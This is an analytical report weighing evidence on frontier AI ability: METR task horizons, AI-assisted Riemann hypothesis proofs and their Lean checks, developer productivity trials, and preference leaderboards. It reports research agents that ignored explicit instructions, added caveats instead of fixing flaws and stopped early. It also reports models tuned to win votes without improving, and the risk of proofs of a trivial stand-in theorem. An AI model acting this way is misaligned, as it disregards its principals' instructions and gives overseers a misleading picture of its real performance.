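Growth could look slow because staff hand over harder tasks as the models improve. In a hypothetical example, 80 of every 100 tasks given to agents in March are routine and 20 are messy. The agents complete 45% of the routine tasks and 20% of the messy ones, which makes 40 successes. By October they complete 80% and 30%. But staff have noticed the improvement and now do the routine jobs differently or bundle them together, so they give the agents 20 routine tasks and 80 messy ones. That also makes 40 successes, so the overall success rate is unchanged even though the agents have improved at both kinds of task.

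OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as its models got better. It's plausible that this change hid progress, but the published data can't confirm it. Staff also learn what agents are good at, and if they responded by handing over more monitoring and less code, the success rate would rise even without a better model. OpenAI sorts tasks by length, but this removes only part of the problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ enormously in difficulty.

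Researchers sometimes give agents instructions that nobody could follow or tools that don't work, and these bad tasks affect the results more than you would think from either side's headline numbers. If 15% of all tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR removes or repairs confusing tasks, so the models it tests don't have this problem. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for bad tasks and says that his conclusions hardly change, but any error in his adjustment matters much more at 80% than at 50%. A steady supply of bad tasks could partly explain why the 80% horizon has grown slowly.

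His case is therefore strongest about what agents can do now. Anyone who reads METR's chart as showing how long a job an employee can safely leave to an agent unchecked will be wrong by a large factor. That is a serious objection to calling current agents autonomous in the sense of OpenAI's Charter. The claim about growth depends on a few months of data from one company, and those data also show rapid improvement at 50% success. Google has published results for only one period, so its data can't show a trend.

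An agent can also be useful without completing a task. If it gets most of the way through a four-hour job and a researcher corrects it in 20 minutes, the job doesn't count as a success on OpenAI's measure, but the researcher has still saved hours of work. This helps explain why staff would give up so much to keep agents that fail at most long tasks. It supports the view that agents are a valuable product more directly than the view that they can replace the person using them.

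### Work that gets no quick feedback

Mistakes are easier to correct when something reveals them immediately, as a failed test does in programming. A scientist who chooses the wrong question may need a year to find out. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautioned that it might not extend to other work. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up also relies on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

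METR has begun to test work whose quality people have to judge. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 in September, one of its five tasks was a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, where the result can be measured by time. Another used a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated for quality. In the November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful.

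The same article says that METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This rating is consistent with the lack of useful designs if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to run. Together, they suggest that the models' judgment is improving but isn't yet good enough to save an expert any work.

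AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more realistic test. A team at Princeton gave agents research questions from two groups of researchers whose AI papers were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

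The agents did propose some directions that impressed the reviewers, but they abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data, and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own AI reviewers pointed out faults, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. They also stopped with more than half of their budget unspent and ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore. A better harness could probably fix those last two failures by preventing agents from finishing early. It's harder to see how a harness could identify which abandoned ideas had been worth pursuing.

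The sample was only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. These are good reasons not to treat the rejections as a measure of how far agents are from doing research. However, the team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs, and the logs support the reviewers' verdict.

OpenAI's researchers likewise attribute most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people. However, some pretraining specialists said they had developed certain solutions jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff still think they are better than the models at choosing what to work on and at judging code, data and scientific writing, though one told the company he was not at all sure this would last.

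Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. A computer can score an agent's code in a few seconds, but an expert needs an afternoon to score its research proposal, and two experts may disagree. METR can therefore draw a long, detailed curve for work that computers can score, but has only a handful of ratings for work that experts must judge. The lack of a steep curve for judgment is not evidence that agents' judgment has stopped improving. But reinforcement learning also needs quick, reliable scores, so the work that is hardest to measure is likely to be the hardest to train for as well.

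## What proofs, discoveries and large software projects show

Success rates measure how agents usually perform, so they can miss a system's best result. In the autumn of 2026, AI helped to produce several results far beyond what one would expect from those rates, including a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics. How much each result shows about AI's abilities depends on what people contributed, who checked it and how many attempts failed.

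### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2. If he was right, the primes follow their expected pattern about as closely as they could. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for counting them is off by at most about 1.1 million. For larger numbers, this limit on the error grows only a little faster than the square root of the number.

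Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced his on 20 November 2026, posting a four-page note and a huge set of computer files, but no proof that a person could read. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said a written version would be unreadable because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

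The files use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software works correctly, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Every definition and step in a Lean proof is code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the step, or on how confident the writer was.

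Lean can't tell whether the theorem in a file is the famous one. Somebody could define a simple function whose zeros obviously lie on the right line, name it "zeta" and prove a trivial theorem about it, and Lean would accept the proof. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. (Mathlib is the shared library of formal mathematics that the proof builds on.) The main checks covered these risks:

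| What could have gone wrong | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| The files prove an easier statement | Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis |
| The code is broken | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The proof relies on an extra assumption | Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found only Lean's three standard axioms |
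| A bug in the kernel lets a false step through | Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof |
| Malicious code in the files deceives the checker | The checkers worked from an inert export of the proof |

The first check is convincing partly because neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording of the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib. The fourth check also goes further than running the same test several times. According to the communities' full text, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to pass an invalid argument if set theory is sound.

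Sutherland published a log of his checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), all 175,187 modules compiled and passed a second run through the kernel. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some extra checks were still running on 22 November, including the standard kernel's run on the complete export. The communities had listed that kernel among the export's checkers a day earlier, so someone else may have finished the run first. None of Sutherland's completed checks had found an error. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors.

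Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the company was about to make its stock market debut. But anyone with enough computing power can check the result without trusting Anthropic, by running the same files through a checker that Anthropic didn't write. Few other claims about frontier AI are this easy to check independently.

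The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't recognised the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported on 27 November that the institute still listed the problem as open. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a journal had published the proof the day Alpöge posted it, he couldn't have qualified for the prize before November 2028. The open listing reflects those rules and isn't evidence of a mistake in the proof.

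Mathematicians still have to understand the argument. According to thezvi, Anthropic has used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. VentureBeat credits the rewrite to Luke Sernau and collaborators and says it has also passed several independent kernel checks. At 40 lines a page, the shorter proof would fill 1,900 pages, which is far too long for a journal article, but a group of specialists could divide it up and read it.

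### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge chose the direction, starting from an argument Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 that proved an analogous result in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a substitute in a long chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He also admitted that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

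These are Alpöge's own recollections. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not who thought of it. Still, Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand the proof, which suggests that Claude did more than type up his mathematics.

The best count of failures comes from an earlier attempt, in the summer of 2026, when the programmer Jarred Sumner set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 subordinate copies of itself to vet each approach. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a weaker result about the zeros, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product. The paper, Claude (2026), names the model as its author, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, take responsibility for communicating the result.

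The accounts differ about how much help Claude had. The paper says Sumner "guided the investigation", whereas Scientific American, citing Anthropic's blog post, says that people did little more than offer Claude encouragement, such as telling it to "believe in itself". If the magazine is right, Claude fell well short in the summer without expert direction and succeeded in the autumn when a number theorist, Alpöge, chose the approach, which would suggest that his guidance mattered a great deal. But Claude itself may have improved between the two attempts, and IBTimes Australia notes that the November announcement didn't identify the version he used.

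Some of the 650 failures may also have been useful. Anthropic's list of routes that Claude explored includes one through a "theta tower", with the verdict "no escape". The November proof depends on a chain of transformations known as theta lifts. The two approaches may have little else in common, but mathematicians often come back to an abandoned idea in a different form.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

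On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in its post "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that those without them could contain errors. The total doesn't show how many are both correct and interesting. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* said in November that confirming the results could take some time.

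Other researchers have been more cautious about what they release. In September Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Alpöge on equations of fluid flow, published three results with Lean-verified proofs. He held back a fourth because Lean hadn't finished checking it, according to Computational Complexity. Even a finished check doesn't show that the formal statements match the informal ones. People judged that for the Riemann proof. But when Anthropic released a Lean proof in November that two classes of algebraic problem differ in difficulty, it acknowledged in its paper that the match "was judged only by AI readers".

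The most celebrated of OpenAI's results is a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that keeps the zeta function's nontrivial zeros at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, never expected to see a proof in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he says the proof uses many things that people had "toyed with" but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

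No mathematician had managed this, even if a critic could call it recombination and not real invention. Much human mathematics also combines known ideas in new ways. Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof is completely different. If closer study confirms this, it will be hard to maintain that the only new problems models solve are of familiar kinds. The proof does have a precursor in Stepanov's work, but mathematicians had known about that work for more than half a century without finding the way from it to the Riemann hypothesis.

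### Discoveries that are harder to credit

Nobody could have shown Claude a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, but Claude may have had that kind of help with an enzyme. On 23 September Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and says it had shared its findings with Claude.

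Laboratory work can show that an enzyme does what its discoverers claim, but not where the idea came from. If Claude had access to the Copenhagen findings when it made its suggestion, the episode is evidence that it can retrieve and apply other people's work, which is useful but isn't discovery. If it didn't have access, it independently reached a result that had taken specialists years, which makes the
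 episode more impressive. An outsider would need to know what was in Claude's training data and in the conversations that led to the announcement to tell which happened. Until then, using the enzyme as evidence for either side would be unwise.

There is less doubt that AI wrote the code in Sumner's other large project. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, and used AI to rewrite it on a different technical foundation. The new version came to 535,496 lines in 11 days. That is about 34 lines a minute around the clock, so no person could have typed it, let alone thought about each line.

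A port is unusually well suited to an AI agent because the original program already exists. Nobody has to decide what the new version should do, and a programmer can run both versions on the same input and compare the results. Sumner also knew the original better than almost anyone, so he could tell where a translation was likely to go wrong. A company that asked for half a million lines of new software from a vague description would have neither advantage.

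Line counts are a poor measure of achievement. The Riemann proof lost more than 99% of its lines and still proved the theorem. Passing tests is also weaker evidence than passing a proof checker, because a test shows that a program behaves correctly on one input, while a proof covers every case the theorem describes. A large port can pass thousands of tests and still contain a serious bug that appears only when a customer does something unusual. The best evidence about the port would be a comparison of its faults with the old version's over many months of use.

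In the Princeton experiment, agents wrote papers on unpublished questions from two groups of AI researchers, and the researchers rejected them. This experiment is less impressive but easier to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues chose the questions beforehand and reported both outcomes. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves. The team got similar results when it repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem probably wasn't specific to one model.

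Two rejections don't rule out a fairly high success rate. Agents that write an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. But at least readers know there were only two attempts.

### The missing denominator

A success rate is a fraction, and announcements usually supply only the top half. Suppose a company publishes 700 correct proofs without disclosing how many problems its model tried:

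| Problems attempted | Proofs published | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| 7,000 | 700 | 10% |
| 70,000 | 700 | 1% |

All three companies could issue the same press release, even though a mathematician with a new problem should try the first company's model before doing anything else, and the last company's model will almost certainly fail. Marcus criticized OpenAI's October release on these grounds, and the criticism applies to any selected set of successes.

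FrontierMath Erdős gives one example of AI's success rate when failures are counted. It consists of 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of unsolved questions. With a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of them, or 3%. All attempts together solved 5, or 7%, at a cost of over $220,000. That is more than $44,000 per solved problem, including the cost of failed attempts.

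Hearing only about the five solutions gives a very different impression from also hearing about the 63 problems that remained, though neither impression is wrong. A 3% success rate is remarkable for research on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, even though it would be far too low for bookkeeping. We can't infer from it the success rate behind OpenAI's manuscripts, which came from a different model and a different set of problems.

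A low success rate matters much less when a computer can recognise a success. If each attempt at a problem has a chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts were independent and each had a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one correct proof. The true figure would be lower, because a model that misunderstands a problem will often misunderstand it again. Lean can pick out a correct proof, so nobody has to read the failed attempts. The same success rate would be useless for writing legal briefs, because a lawyer would have to read through the 300 to find a good one.

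When checking is automatic, a company can turn a rare success into a reliable one by paying for more attempts. The result may look like a large jump in intelligence, because an observer who sees only the proof can't tell whether the model found it on the first attempt or the thousandth. This supports part of the case for calling frontier AI a compute-intensive product.

However, extra attempts help only if the model already has a reasonable chance of succeeding. There are so many possible 76,000-line files that no amount of computing would find the Riemann proof by trying them at random. Claude had to propose useful steps often enough for the search to make progress. The proof therefore shows that language models can contribute original mathematics, and it would show this even if Claude had failed a million times first.

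### Work that no computer can check

A checked proof is much weaker evidence about jobs where a person has to judge the result. LeCun responded to the Riemann announcement by saying that AI still can't learn to drive as a teenager does. That is a fair warning against inferring general ability from one achievement, as are the weaker results METR found on tasks that need judgment.

Computers can only partly check work in theoretical physics, because they can verify the mathematics but not whether it describes the world. On 15 November, OpenAI published an example by the physicist Nathaniel Craig, then a visiting scientist at the company. Physicists have tried for decades to define the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles, on a grid of separate points. Craig supplied a strategy, and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work, parts of which were in Lean. He calls the result "far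 more an answer in principle than an answer in practice", and important questions about it are still open.

Ten days later Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, posted a much more ambitious 83-page paper proposing a way to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. He worked on it with Astra, using about 400 million tokens. The paper claims to recover several known results, including a formula for the entropy of black holes. Journalists asked in headlines whether Astra had found the theory of everything.

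VentureBeat describes the paper as unverified and actively contested. Matching known formulas is a good sign, but a wrong theory can match them too, especially when its author knows the answers in advance. Other physicists will have to decide whether the paper's assumptions are reasonable and whether it predicts anything new. They may disagree about both for years, whereas the Lean community certified 17 million lines in one day.

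## Users' reports compared with measured results

Most people judge AI by whether it seems to help with their own work. A user report is a person's own account of what a system did for them, without a controlled comparison, and such reports are often very positive. Platformer cites a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers in which 92% of daily AI users said they were more productive than their peers. People who find AI useless don't use it every day, so the figure is little guide to everyone else's experience. The survey also can't show whether the 92% are right. That requires measuring the same kind of work with and without AI, as METR did with programmers in 2025.

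### A coin flip for every task

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. The trial had four steps:

1. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as bug fixes and new features, of up to about two hours each.
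2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip assigned the task to one condition or the other.
4. The developer did the work, usually with the screen recording, and reported the time it took, including any corrections after a colleague's review.

On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. If a coin flip had not decided which tasks allowed AI, developers would probably have used it on the tasks that suited it, and METR's results would have mixed differences between the tasks with the effect of AI. Because the tasks were listed in advance, nobody could look more productive by splitting one job into three.

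The developers finished 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. In a sample this small, a coin flip can produce unequal groups, and the AI tasks were slightly harder, going by the developers' own forecasts. They took 34% longer on average. METR adjusted for the difference in difficulty with a regression, in simplified form:

log(time taken) = a + b × (1 with AI, 0 without) + d × log(forecast time without AI)

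The effect of AI is then e^b − 1. If b is 0.174, for example, the task takes 1.19 times as long, which is METR's estimate of 19% more time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and results look like this:

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
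| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 (interval 102 to 139) |

The slowdown might be tiny, since the interval starts at 2%, but the misjudgement is much more certain. Developers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, and even the most favourable end of the interval is a small loss. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), which suggests they could tell which tasks would take longest even though they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

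### Why the developers were slower and felt faster

METR examined 21 possible causes. It found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't tell about the other ten. The five likely causes were that the developers:

- expected too much of AI, and so may have used it when it didn't help;
- already knew their code extremely well;
- worked on large, complicated projects;
- got unreliable output, accepting fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions;
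- relied on unwritten knowledge about the project that the AI didn't have.

Inaccurate timekeeping probably didn't cause the measured slowdown. On the same tasks, METR found a slowdown of 25% using the length of the screen recordings and 24% using the reported times.

Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, maintains jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser in over a million lines of code. He reported that when he had an agent write tests, it ignored conventions it could have copied from neighbouring files, so he had to keep checking its work and rewriting his instructions. One job that he expected to take 30 minutes took over four hours with AI. He gives this example little weight because he both overestimated and underestimated how long tasks would take, with and without AI.

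Denicola also found that getting an agent to do repetitive work was more fun than doing it himself, though he didn't think it was faster. Some other participants told METR that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. People may judge their speed partly by how bored or tired they feel, which would explain the gap, but this is only a guess. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, told Davison that the study doesn't fully explain why the developers misjudged their speed.

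The programmer Simon Willison suspected that a steep learning curve explained the result. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor, and the one developer with over 50 hours' experience of it worked faster with AI. Rush replied that earlier studies had found gains among developers with no more experience than these participants had. He added that heavy users might become worse at working without AI, which would make it look more helpful than it is. A second participant has since told METR that he'd had over 100 hours of experience, and he had been slower with AI. With both included, the gain for experienced users drops from about 25% to roughly zero.

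The choice of tasks is a better objection to the trial. Denicola picked 19 tasks that he expected to be fairly small from a backlog of bugs, missing features and gaps in the tests. Another participant held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as open-ended ones that were hard to define in advance. AI may help most with the kind of work that was held back. One developer estimated that a task using an unfamiliar tool would have taken three hours longer without AI. The trial may therefore understate how much AI helped these developers in their work as a whole. But this doesn't explain why their reports differed from the measured results, because METR asked them about the tasks they had done in the study.

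Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows down most programmers, or that later tools would slow down the programmers in their trial. Today's agents are far more capable, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI. It remains much more relevant as evidence of how well people can judge how much AI helps them.

### The follow-up of February 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among programmers. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they supplied data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time a task took with AI:

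| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR's post calls the result for returning developers a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown, but the minus sign means that tasks took less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the estimate for this group as "essentially unchanged", although it changed direction. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects the opposite mistake of presenting an 18% boost as an established fact, even though both new intervals include zero.

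METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for this reason, including one who avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another developer completed none of the tasks he had to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

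An invented example shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. A developer has ten tasks, each of which would take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to 12 minutes each. Over all ten, AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 14.6, a saving of 27%. If the developer submits only the seven unaffected tasks to a trial, even a perfectly run trial will measure no saving.

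METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. This is plausible, but part of METR's evidence is what participants said in conversation, and participants had been wrong about the same question in the first trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, gives a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample and between 5% and 25% depending on the context. Its author deliberately used some assumptions that favour a large effect.

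The refusals are also evidence, because someone who turns down $50 an hour to work on their own project without AI must value AI a good deal. But most of the original developers also chose to keep using a tool that had, on average, made them slower.

### What people report now

As trials became harder to run, METR (2026) tried a more careful survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Asked how much more value they produced, respondents gave median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. For instance, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the project didn't need one.

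METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. In one other case, agents seemed to be producing an impressive amount, though METR thought quantity had risen more than value. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected.

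Only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed replied, so enthusiasts could easily be over-represented. METR also has no good way to correct the answers, because it knows of only one study that compared people's impressions with experimental results on the same measure. In that study, METR's own 2025 trial, the two differed by about 40 percentage points. Tools and work have changed since then, so the gap today might be larger, smaller or in the other direction.

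Staff at AI companies give some of the highest estimates. In October, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain, double their answer of a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because of the small sample and how it framed the questions.

A researcher could honestly report a 12-fold gain even though METR found that the company's rate of progress had only about doubled. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and doesn't change the other half, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, or 54%. The researcher is then about 1.85 times as productive, but would report a 12-fold gain if thinking mainly of the half that AI sped up.

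### From code written to software used

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, to study 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (packages of proposed changes to code). By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

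AI didn't necessarily cause all of this increase. To allow for other influences, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. About 12% came as soon as a developer adopted AI, and the rest built up with use. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods miss part of an effect that grows over time, but they accept that its exact size is uncertain.

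The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose along with the total, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company was unusually well suited to AI, with unlimited access to commercial tools, so the researchers treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

In parts of the codebase created before 2022, the gain was only 12%, compared with 44% in newer parts, and the 12% could have been due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which people worked on large, old projects. An enthusiast starting a new app and a sceptic maintaining a 15-year-old system may both be describing their experience accurately.

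As the amount of code grew, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote fewer comments on the changes they did review. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, although some faults take longer to appear. *Vibe Coding* cites worse results from the analytics company Faros AI, whose panel covers 22,000 developers. Bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than productivity.

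*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines whether AI tools that increase coding also increase the amount of software people release and use. In data on more than 100,000 developers, commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents. But MIT Sloan reports that AI users started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

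They attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. People still have to decide what to build, check it and release it, and AI is a poor substitute for that effort. The researchers put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A simplified formula with that elasticity, giving AI and people equal weight, shows what this implies:

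output = ((AI⁻³ + human⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If the AI and human inputs both start at 1, output is 1. Raising the AI input to 2.8, to match the 180% increase in commits, raises output to 1.24 if the human input stays at 1. Unlimited AI input would raise it only to 1.26. A system that could also do the human part would remove this limit. The bottleneck is therefore some evidence that current agents can't do that part, or at least that companies don't yet trust them to.

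The lack of extra app usage is weaker evidence. People have limited time for apps, so a better app may replace another without adding to total usage. Many programs also never reach an app store because companies write them for their own use.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates productivity from lines of code instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa calculates that AI must have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that lines of code also rose about eightfold (741%) among the developers in Demirer's study who used interactive agents, but releases rose by only 20%, which is a reason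 to doubt Kwa's assumption. Research isn't the same as releasing apps, so his conclusion could still be right.

### Profit, revenue and adoption

The gains look even smaller in companies' reported profits. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on profit, the same share as a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has doubled most employees' output. However, the effect could have grown among those firms without changing their share, and firms that all save money in the same way may have to pass the savings on to customers. The figure is also self-reported, and managers may find it no easier than programmers do to judge what would have happened without AI.

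Spending and adoption have meanwhile risen quickly. He and his colleagues cite a survey in which more than 70% of developers reported using AI daily in 2026. At the company they studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, which is little compared with a programmer's salary, so even a modest gain would justify it.

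Revenue is better evidence of value than praise because paying customers, such as those who keep renewing a subscription, lose money if they are wrong. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but they didn't have to do it. Neither did the OpenAI researchers who said what they would trade for their agents.

Customers may pay for speed, convenience or more enjoyable work, or because they fear falling behind competitors. Sales therefore show that people find the product worth the price, but they don't measure how much of a person's work it can do.

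### Votes for the better answer

Preference leaderboards pool a huge number of small user reports. On LMArena, the best known, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on the scale used in chess:

chance that voters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A 100-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time, and a 20-point lead only about 53%. The format avoids some problems with ordinary user reports, because voters don't know which company they are judging and they compare two answers side by side instead of trying to remember how long a job used to take. But they seldom find out whether the answer worked, so a clear, confident reply with a mistake can beat a correct one that is harder to read.

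*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, accused LMArena of favouring large companies. It reported that a few developers had tested many private versions of their models and published only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 such versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also argued that these companies received far more of the voting data, which they could use to train models to do well on the site. LMArena disputed some of the paper's figures and replied that any developer could submit models for testing before release, and that developers who choose the version people like best are giving users what they want.

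LMArena's reply is reasonable if the purpose is to find out which chatbot people enjoy using. New votes after a release should also correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because the developer trained the model to please voters. Such a model will keep winning votes whether or not it has become better at the work.

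## How much weight users' reports should carry

A user's report can be honest and accurate and still be almost no help in deciding between the two views of frontier AI. Its weight depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

odds after the report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds alone, however impressive the report sounds.

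### Stories and samples

These systems have so many users that striking stories are inevitable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in April 2025, and it has grown a great deal since. Suppose that 1.2 billion people now use it each week and that each of them tries one ambitious task. Three systems of very different quality would produce these results:

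| Chance that an attempt succeeds spectacularly | Expected success stories a week | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,200,000 | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,200 | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1.2 | 70% |

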